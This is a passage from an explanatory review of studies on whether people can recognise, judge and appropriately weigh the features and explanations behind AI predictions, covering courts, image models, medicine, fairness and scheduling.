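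Naming the feature did not make it easy to measure, however. Two people's ratings of the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.14. A judge who had read that the network relied on grooming might therefore still be unsure how well-groomed a particular defendant was. A study can reduce this noise by averaging several ratings per photograph, but a judge has only their own impression.

To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone. They made new morphs from it and showed them to 52 participants, who gave descriptions. About 22 per cent of the comments referred to a wide, full or heavy face. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for heavier-faced defendants, and separate ratings confirmed this relation.

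Even so, most of what the network had learned remained unnamed. Grooming, heaviness and all the previously known features together explained 27 per cent of the variation in its scores. For judges' actual decisions, the two new features had an R² of 0.0061, less than a fifth of the network's 0.0331. Some of the remaining variation in the scores must be error rather than undiscovered features. The researchers could have repeated the procedure to look for a third or fourth feature, though they don't know how many rounds would be practical.

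### What practitioners already knew

People who work in the courts may not have noticed these features before. The researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The staff talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the social circumstances behind a record. Race was the only aspect of a defendant's appearance that anyone mentioned.

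The staff then made 360 forecasts from pairs of real mug shots. They did much better than ordinary participants and about as well as the network, with an R² of 0.0165 compared with 0.0166 for the network. When asked afterwards which aspects of the defendants' appearance mattered, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but other features came up far more often.

Together, the staff's and the network's predictions had an R² of 0.0338, almost exactly the sum of their separate R² values. Combining them would have added little if both had relied on the same features, so the staff saw something in the faces, but apparently not the features the network used. The sample is small, though, and people can use a feature without being able to name it.

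Another of the paper's experiments suggests that people do use these features without realising it. The researchers asked online participants to act as judges. They gave each defendant a charge and a criminal record, and randomly morphed the photograph to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects were about as large as that of moving a defendant 4 to 6 places up a 100-place ranking by risk of rearrest. Similar participants had needed dozens of morphed pairs, with feedback, before they could describe the feature.

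### The two accuracy figures

The figures of 51.4 and 67 per cent come from different tasks, so the rise may not be the benefit of a better explanation. The right answer was the defendant the judge had jailed when people compared real mug shots, and the face the network scored higher when they compared morphs. A judge's decision depends on the charge, the hearing and perhaps the judge's mood, while the network's score depends only on the image.

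The network's own performance limits how much people could gain from understanding its rule. Its AUC of 0.625 means that it gives a randomly chosen jailed defendant a higher score than a randomly chosen released one 62.5 per cent of the time. On the practitioners' matched pairs, its AUC was 0.576. People looking at morphs therefore scored higher than the network would on real pairs. Even if the first group had understood the rule perfectly, their score would have risen only from 51.4 per cent to about 60.

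The morphs also exaggerate the differences between real defendants. In the paper's example, the morphs' predicted chances of jail ran from 13 to 41 per cent, while the averages for the lowest and highest quarters of real defendants were about 13 and 33 per cent. Two real defendants picked at random will usually be closer than the two ends of the morph range, and the difference between them will be mixed up with differences in lighting, expression and bone structure.

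The fairest evidence of learning is that participants' accuracy within the morph task rose from near chance to 67 per cent. They clearly learned something about the network, but even after seeing 30 of the exaggerated pairs, they got about a third wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan report no test of whether the same participants could then do better on real mug shots, which is the skill a person using decision support would need.

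### A feature that predicts judges

The network predicted judges' decisions. Grooming could be a useful guide to those decisions but a poor guide to what defendants will do if released.

Ludwig and Mullainathan examined how far the face is a legitimate sign of risk. The network's mug-shot score predicted rearrest among released defendants. But for risk alone to explain how strongly judges respond to faces, the relation would have to be almost twice as strong as it was (a coefficient of 1.141 instead of 0.613). Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the relation could in theory be much stronger among them. To make up the difference, it would have to be nearly five times as strong as among the released, which the researchers consider implausible. Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of risk, because police may respond to how people look too.

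They tentatively conclude that the network had largely found an error in judges' decisions. If that's right, learning to recognise the feature gives a judge no reason to jail scruffier defendants more often, though it gives her some reason to check whether she already does. In any decision-support model that learns from past human decisions, a feature may predict those decisions well because people were using it wrongly.

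### Pointing to features inside image models

Morphing conveys one overall direction of change. Another approach breaks a model's internal activity into units that each respond to a visual feature, then tests whether people can tell what each unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did this for six image models, using the sparse autoencoders described earlier to obtain the units.

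To select units that mattered to the models' predictions, the study took the three that contributed most to the model's classification of each of 559 everyday photographs. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different units per model. Participants learned about a unit from nine photographs that activated it strongly, nine heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. They saw far more than users of a typical decision-support system, who see a single heatmap.

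Some participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the unit would respond. The score depends on how strongly the unit responds at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a weaker response than the clicked one, and q is the same share for a pixel with the average response, the score is

s = 0.5 × p / q when p is below q, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − q) / (1 − q) otherwise

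A click on a spot with an average response scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores close to 1. For example, if the average response is stronger than 70 per cent of pixels and the participant clicks on a spot stronger than 91 per cent, the score is 0.85.

Other participants described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a separate image-and-text model to measure how well each description matched the photographs. A description of a different unit would score about 0.19 on this measure. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

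| Model | Pointing score (out of 100) | Match of description to images | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small, supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

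The two supervised models learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a base for many tasks.

People scored well above 50 on the pointing task for every model, so with enough examples they can often recognise the features an image model relies on. The scores may somewhat overstate this ability, because many features in everyday photographs belong to the main object, and someone who always clicked on that object might score above 50 without understanding the unit.

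Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst.

The best predictor of a high score was how concentrated a unit's responses were. People found features easier to locate (a correlation of 0.91) and describe (0.99) in models whose units responded to small, well-defined areas. This fits the trouble with saliency maps for faces, where a map has no particular spot to highlight for age or grooming because both are spread over the whole face.

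An earlier kind of test overstated how well people could recognise what activates a unit in a model. Participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. After the researchers corrected for this, the ranking of the two models reversed.

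### Whether better models use features that are harder to see

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, which seems to point towards a growing gap between people and models. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. However, the comparison includes only one supervised model. Training on labelled categories may also favour features with everyday names, which would give that model an advantage in this test.

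*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared saliency maps from a large collection of image models with the parts of photographs that people marked, in an online game, as most useful for recognising the object. The maps' similarity to people's marks rose with model accuracy, up to a model that captured about half the variation in the marks, and fell sharply among still more accurate models. Some of these relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

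People may be able to see the features a model uses even if they don't use those features themselves. Most people ignore a watermark when identifying a bird, for example, but would notice it at once if someone pointed to it. The comparison also relies on saliency maps, so a model could count as similar to people if it used the same region as they did, even for a reason they wouldn't understand.

Colin and colleagues found some evidence that people locate a model's features more easily when the model groups things into the same broad categories as people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass (a correlation of 0.84 on one dataset). Whether the model relied on the same regions as people had almost no relation to how easily people could locate its features (0.14).

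They conclude that a model's capability has no relation to how easily people can understand its features, but six models are too few to tell, and it remains possible that better models tend to have less recognisable features. For image classification and for outlining objects, all the correlations between model performance and people's scores were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with six models a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be significant. On a third task, working out which parts of an image belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero.

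Neither study implies that the gap is inevitable. DINOv3, whose training encourages concentrated features, was much easier for people than DINOv2 and is one of the most capable of the six models. Linsley and colleagues also trained models to match people's marks while learning to classify, which brought the models' features closer to those people use. Designers who want recognisable features may have to train for them, because more capable models won't necessarily have them.

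### What doctors can name in medical images

These experiments used faces and everyday photographs, and most participants had no special training. Doctors know far more about medical images and may have names for features that a layperson would miss. But in recent studies of explanations for medical images, doctors mostly had an easier task than naming a feature.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) describes a system that altered photographs of healthy retinas to show diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and altered photographs of diseased retinas to look healthy. Five ophthalmologists sorted 20 real and 20 altered photographs into healthy and diseased. They were right on 81 per cent of the real ones and 78 per cent of the altered ones, so the alterations evidently looked like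 signs of the disease. But the ophthalmologists already knew those signs, and nobody asked them to name what had changed. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed the quality of 100 generated mammograms, which also gives little evidence of whether they could identify the features behind a prediction.

Other researchers have used software to name the features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, broke the activity of a chest X-ray model into units and used a medical language model to label them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) also reports that units from medical image models can be described in words. Sensible labels are a useful start, but these methods don't test whether a radiologist could find the features on a new image.

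Two projects went further and produced new features that people could look for. In the first, described in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a team led by Oruç trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists can't normally do this. Before they were trained, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts, but they improved considerably afterwards.

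The team studied visualisations of the network and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. According to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2023) reprinted on a science blog, nine of the 14 were significant in an independent set of photographs and five were confirmed in another test on new data. The confirmed differences included longer and more branched blood vessels in men. Nearly two thirds of the features that experienced researchers thought they saw were therefore not confirmed. An expert reading a heatmap in a clinic has no second dataset for checking what they think they see.

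The second project applied morphing to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles called leads. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer, 2026) describes a model trained on records from a Swedish health system to predict which patients would die suddenly from a heart problem within a year. A second, generative model then altered ECGs to raise or lower the predicted risk.

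The altered recordings revealed a feature that doctors had not described before. Patient Care Online (2026) identifies it as a slurred end to the main upward spike in the lead called aVL. Because the model predicted deaths rather than doctors' decisions, this feature, unlike a defendant's grooming, could be a reason to act. It also added information to a known warning sign, a shift in the heart's electrical axis, and contributed about as much as that sign did. Patient Care Online cautions that the findings should not change practice before trials are done.

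One of the journal's referees was surprised that so much seemed to depend on a single lead, and asked how well the others predicted death. The team then found that predictive power was spread broadly across the leads, although the visible feature was concentrated in aVL. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slurring would therefore be using only part of what the model relies on. Scientific American describes the slurring as a feature that a cardiologist "could learn to spot". It would take another experiment to test how reliably cardiologists would spot it on an ordinary ECG, without an exaggerated version beside it.

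## Whether people notice when a model relies on the wrong feature

Someone can see which feature a model relies on without realising that it is a bad one. To notice the problem, they have to see the feature, know that it is irrelevant or unfair, and infer that it makes this particular prediction less reliable. Each step needs different knowledge.

### What noticing requires

Suppose the model in the emergency department gives a high probability of pneumothorax because the X-ray shows a chest drain. To notice this, the clinician needs an explanation that singles out the drain, and she must know how to read it. To recognise that the drain is a poor basis for the prediction, she needs medical knowledge about when doctors insert drains. To judge how far to trust the prediction, she needs to know something about the model, such as how often it is wrong when a drain is visible.

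That last inference is easy to get wrong, because a prediction based on the wrong feature can still be true. The patient may have both a drain and a collapsed lung. The clinician should therefore discount the prediction and rely on her own reading of the film, rather than assume the opposite. The shortcut also makes the model less reliable on films without a drain, but those films have no drain for the heatmap to highlight, so she would have to remember the problem from earlier cases.

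Noticing that a model relies on the wrong feature sometimes takes knowledge that has little to do with medicine. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. This works as long as priests mostly visit dying patients, but the predictions could go wrong if that changed. A doctor could foresee the problem only by knowing how the hospital arranges such visits, and an explanation of the model wouldn't include that information.

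### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians resist a biased model. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

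The clinicians assessed two vignettes without help, then six with a model's prediction for each and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. Researchers trained it to predict a patient's age from the X-ray, then presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got high scores. The model's heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs.

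The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports the change in accuracy in each condition:

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73 |
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 | 76 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | 62 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | 64 |

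Clinicians who ignored the biased model should have stayed at about 73 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points less among clinicians shown heatmaps than among those without them, but that difference may be due to chance. Each group made about 2,000 judgements with the biased model, so the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 3 points, or more if some clinicians were consistently better than others. The same margin applies to the heatmaps' 1.5-point advantage with the standard model. The biased model mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

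The researchers meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they expected participants to notice the model was using areas unrelated to the disease and to stop relying on it. A real shortcut would often be harder to spot because the misleading feature, such as a drain, may lie right beside the collapsed lung.

The accuracy figures don't show why the clinicians went wrong. Some may not have looked at the heatmaps, which eye-tracking can check. Others may have noticed the highlighted bones without realising that the highlighting made the prediction suspect. Others may have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that doctors don't know about. That assumption was wrong here, though a feature that seems strange can be a valid basis for a prediction.

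The participants were younger than average and took part through an online survey. They were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and others might understand the heatmaps better. Repeating the experiment with radiologists would be useful.

Experience seems to help in some settings. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but a novice may treat it as further evidence. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) also found that misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones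 brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

The clinicians in the heatmap experiment also had plenty of medical knowledge, but they may have less opportunity to use it when reading a heatmap. A doctor can recognise a false statement about a disease, but has to work out what a coloured patch over the spine implies about the model before medical knowledge can help.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

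A clinician can recognise a bone when a heatmap highlights one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also reveal a shortcut that the user has no reason to suspect. They put artificial signals into training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, so they could check each explanation against a known answer. Researchers usually can't do this with a model trained on ordinary data.

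Researchers tested feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that someone has chosen to test. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

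Each method relies largely on the user to identify the feature. Users have to think of background blur before they can test for it as a concept. A heatmap might highlight the background without showing that the blur matters, just as a heatmap of a face doesn't show whether age or grooming matters. Influential training images might all have blurred backgrounds, but they will also have many other things in common.

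Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attributions can give false alarms, suggesting that a model relies on a shortcut when it doesn't. Most predictions may be sound, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a model relies on the drain in 10 films out of 100, and the heatmap highlights the drain in 6 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. A clinician who distrusts the prediction whenever the heatmap highlights the drain would be right to do so in only 6 of 24 cases.

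*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some explanation methods. It compares explanations from models that learned a shortcut with those from models that didn't. If the two sets differ consistently, the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut, even if nobody knew in advance what to look for.

The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that its reader does not recognise. A developer who can train a second model without the shortcut could compare the two models' explanations, but a clinician sees only one model's explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

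### When explanations highlight gender

A gendered word such as "she" is easy to see, unlike a background blur, and most people have views about whether a model should use it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested what people do when an explanation highlights such words. They recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Every participant saw the same AI recommendations and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

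The researchers trained two simple models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose biographies on which the two models agreed. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and the third saw no highlights.

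The AI's recommendations were right for 8 of the 14 biographies. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. The AI classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 when they saw the gendered words and 3.53 when they saw the job-related ones. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gendered words. But these overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59.5 per cent without highlights, 56.9 per cent with the job-related words and 58.0 per cent with the gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

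The selection of biographies helps to explain this. When the AI recommended "teacher" for a woman, it was right three times and wrong three times, and the same was true when it recommended "professor" for a man. Someone who overrode these recommendations only because the AI had used gender would have been right half the time. To do better, they would have had to judge the biography on its other details. Participants who thought the AI less fair overrode it more often (52 per cent of the time at the lowest fairness rating and 31 per cent at the highest), but their correct and mistaken overrides increased at about the same rate.

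Highlighting gendered words changed the balance of errors between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3 per cent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of the men. With the gendered words highlighted, they made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men, and the gap fell from about 19 percentage points to 9.7. The decisions were fairer by the usual measure of equal error rates, but participants were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

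When the highlighted words looked relevant, the AI was making the same stereotyped mistakes, but participants corrected fewer of its mistakes about men than people who saw no highlights did. The gaps between men and women also widened. Participants could have noticed the bias only by comparing the AI's errors for men and women over many biographies.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also reports that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature correlated with one. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling people about the bias or the proxy's correlation helped them recognise bias through a proxy and make fairer decisions, presumably because the explanations lacked this information.

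### How people do catch a model's errors

The 2023 think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues shows how people sometimes notice that a model relies on the wrong feature. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with a model's prediction.

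For half of the assisted cases, participants saw feature attributions as a bar chart or coloured words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 and wrong on 6.

When participants overrode the model, they relied on three kinds of intuition. The first was about the outcome. For example, a participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored a prediction that contradicted what they knew. The second was about the features. One participant pointed out that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person wasn't mainly a professor. The third was about the model's limits, as when participants saw that it had been wrong on similar cases.

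Of these, only intuition about features requires people to notice that the model relies on the wrong feature. A person with a strong view of the outcome can correct the model without looking at the explanation, and past mistakes on similar cases give people reason to doubt the model, whatever caused those mistakes.

Participants did better with examples than with feature attributions, as their accuracy shows:

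| Task | Alone (%) | With feature attributions (%) | With similar examples (%) | Model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Biographies | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 62.5 |

The difference was largest when the model was wrong. When participants had been right on their own, they stayed right in 24 of 38 cases with examples and 13 of 31 with feature attributions. When they had also been wrong on their own, they found the right answer in 10 of 40 cases with examples and 3 of 47 with feature attributions.

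The recordings suggest why the attributions did so badly. Participants who had no strong view of a case tended to defer to the model if they found nothing clearly wrong with its explanation. The highlighted words also drew participants' attention away from the rest of the text, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less".

Some participants noticed bad features but followed the model anyway. In the biography task, participants who saw attributions switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one 10 times. In 4 of those cases they had disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. They had judged the feature correctly but hadn't concluded that the prediction was unreliable. Four cases are very few, but accuracy scores would not have shown this kind of failure.

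Noticing a questionable feature could also do harm. Participants occasionally abandoned a correct answer that matched the model's, mainly because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

The examples helped most by showing the model's past mistakes. The model had been wrong on both examples in 23 of the 78 cases where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong. Much of the improvement therefore came from a warning that the model was unreliable on similar cases, which people could act on without knowing which feature caused the errors.

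The comparison therefore puts feature attributions at a slight disadvantage, because they were shown without true answers. In the income task, reversing the model's prediction when it was wrong on both examples, and following it otherwise, would have scored 75 per cent on those cases, slightly better than participants did with examples. Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who used only examples that the model had classified correctly and found that they had no advantage over feature attributions. This is consistent with the idea that people benefited from seeing the model's mistakes.

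But a few participants also learned features from the examples. In one case, the model labelled a professor as a teacher. The participant noticed that the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did both examples, which described professors. The explanation had not pointed out this feature, but the participant used it to override the model correctly.

The study is small and exploratory. The gain from examples over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual. Many misjudged which format helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature attributions, 7 had done better with examples.

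### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

The examples told people directly when the model had been wrong. In practice, physicians might have to discover this from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they would do so, using two experiments with 223 participants who said they were practising doctors.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians got no explanation of the labels and no other information about the patients. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

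The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
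| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat and then rated the drug as more effective in the group they had treated more. In the second, they also judged an ineffective drug to be substantially effective. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

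In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look right. Physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so at the average treatment rates, about 19 of those 30 patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the other group. To see that the label meant nothing, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups, not total recoveries.

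Even a physician who made that comparison might not have been able to reject the label. At the average rates, a physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 28 points, while the average ratings differed by only 18.5. A physician who began by trusting the AI could reasonably have kept believing in a difference of that size. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that physicians failed to learn about the labels than it first appears.

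That defence doesn't work for the useless drug. In the second experiment, a physician who compared treated with untreated "high sensitivity" patients would usually have found that their recovery rates differed by no more than about 40 points, well below the average rating of 67.6. In both experiments the rating for this group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage without considering how many untreated patients recovered.

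The task was artificial, and real physicians would know much more about each patient. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and think many probably assumed it had. They suggest physicians might have given more weight to the recoveries if the AI had been described as experimental. But even a sceptical physician would have found the label hard to test, because testing it meant withholding the drug from more of the patients who, according to the AI, stood to benefit most. A doctor with real patients would have good reason not to do that.

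## Whether people read an explanation and give it the right weight

The physicians who followed meaningless labels had only the labels to guide them. Most systems offer more than labels, but an explanation can improve a decision only if the person reads it and gives it the right weight.

An explanation can fail to improve decisions in three ways. People may not read it. They may read it but decide exactly as they would have without it. Or it may persuade them to follow the advice whether or not the advice is right, so that the mistakes it causes cancel out the ones it prevents. Average accuracy could be much the same in all three cases, so some researchers also record where people look, how long they take and when they change their minds.

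When the advice is a number, such as a drug dose, there is a standard measure of the weight a person gives it, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, apply to prescriptions:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 200 millilitres of fluid an hour, the model recommends 400 and she settles on 250. She has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres between her plan and the recommendation, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. If she and the model were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a weight of 0.5 would be best on average. The best weight gets closer to 1 as the model becomes more accurate compared with her.

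When a diagnosis is yes or no, people can't move partway toward the model's answer, so the only measure of the weight they give its advice is reliance, which is how often people who disagree with the model switch to its answer. An explanation that helps people weigh advice should widen the gap between their reliance on right advice and on wrong advice, while one that is merely persuasive will increase their reliance on both.

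### Where physicians look

Nagendran and colleagues put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by prescribing fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could change the doses they had prescribed. Four recommendations were safe and two were deliberately extreme. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

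The AI was fictitious, but the screen showed four realistic explanations of its advice: the five most important features, the three past cases that had influenced the AI most, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, and how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. They also rejected unsafe advice more often. But nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

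This is weak evidence that physicians neglect explanations when they need them. The increase from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, not so far below the increase of a little over a third for the whole screen. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A physician who read them closely could have noticed that they didn't fit an extreme dose, but the explanations themselves contained no sign of the error.

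How much the physicians looked at the screen was not strongly related to how much weight they gave the advice. Their ratings of the explanations also did not match how much they looked at them. They rated the past cases well below the other explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, yet looked at that part of the screen about six times as much as its size would predict. The past cases contained a lot of text, so the physicians may have needed longer to read them.

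### Skipping the explanation

People skip explanations even without time pressure. Spillner and colleagues asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using the students' grades, family background and tuition debts. The 283 participants in their analysis each judged 15 students. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some participants got no explanation, while the others got feature attributions as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

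The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the hidden instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of all cases.

Participants had little reason to read as far as the instruction, though the researchers at first drew the natural conclusion that they had been careless. The instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across the study, people took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because people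 spent longer on the harder cases.

Skipping an explanation can be a reasonable way to save effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which people could check an AI's work by studying its explanation or by doing the task themselves. The two options took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. Vasconcelos, a researcher interviewed in the article, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. But interpreting a heatmap, for example, may be as hard as reading the X-ray itself.

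The habit is harmful when the person and the model make the same mistake. If a clinician and the model both miss a collapsed lung, the clinician will probably glance at the explanation and move on, although a careful look might have made her doubt both of them. In the dropout study, when participants' answer matched the AI's, they abandoned it in only 0.68 per cent of cases.

### Looking without deciding differently

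Ward managers who draw up nurses' shifts did look at explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift is likely to have too many staff. The 16 participants were hospital staff, including 12 managers or assistant managers with a lot of scheduling experience. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order varied, and the participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

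| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The shift in attention was statistically significant, but the changes in acceptance and confidence were not. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people who were given reasons had less need to check the plan by eye. That may be true, but the plan shows a manager whether moving a nurse would leave another shift short. People who check it less and accept just as many suggestions may be relying on the system's explanation instead of checking for themselves.

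The experiment can't show whether that did any harm, because it measured how many suggestions people accepted, not how many of those were good. The averages would also stay the same if the reasons led people to accept better suggestions and decline worse ones. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

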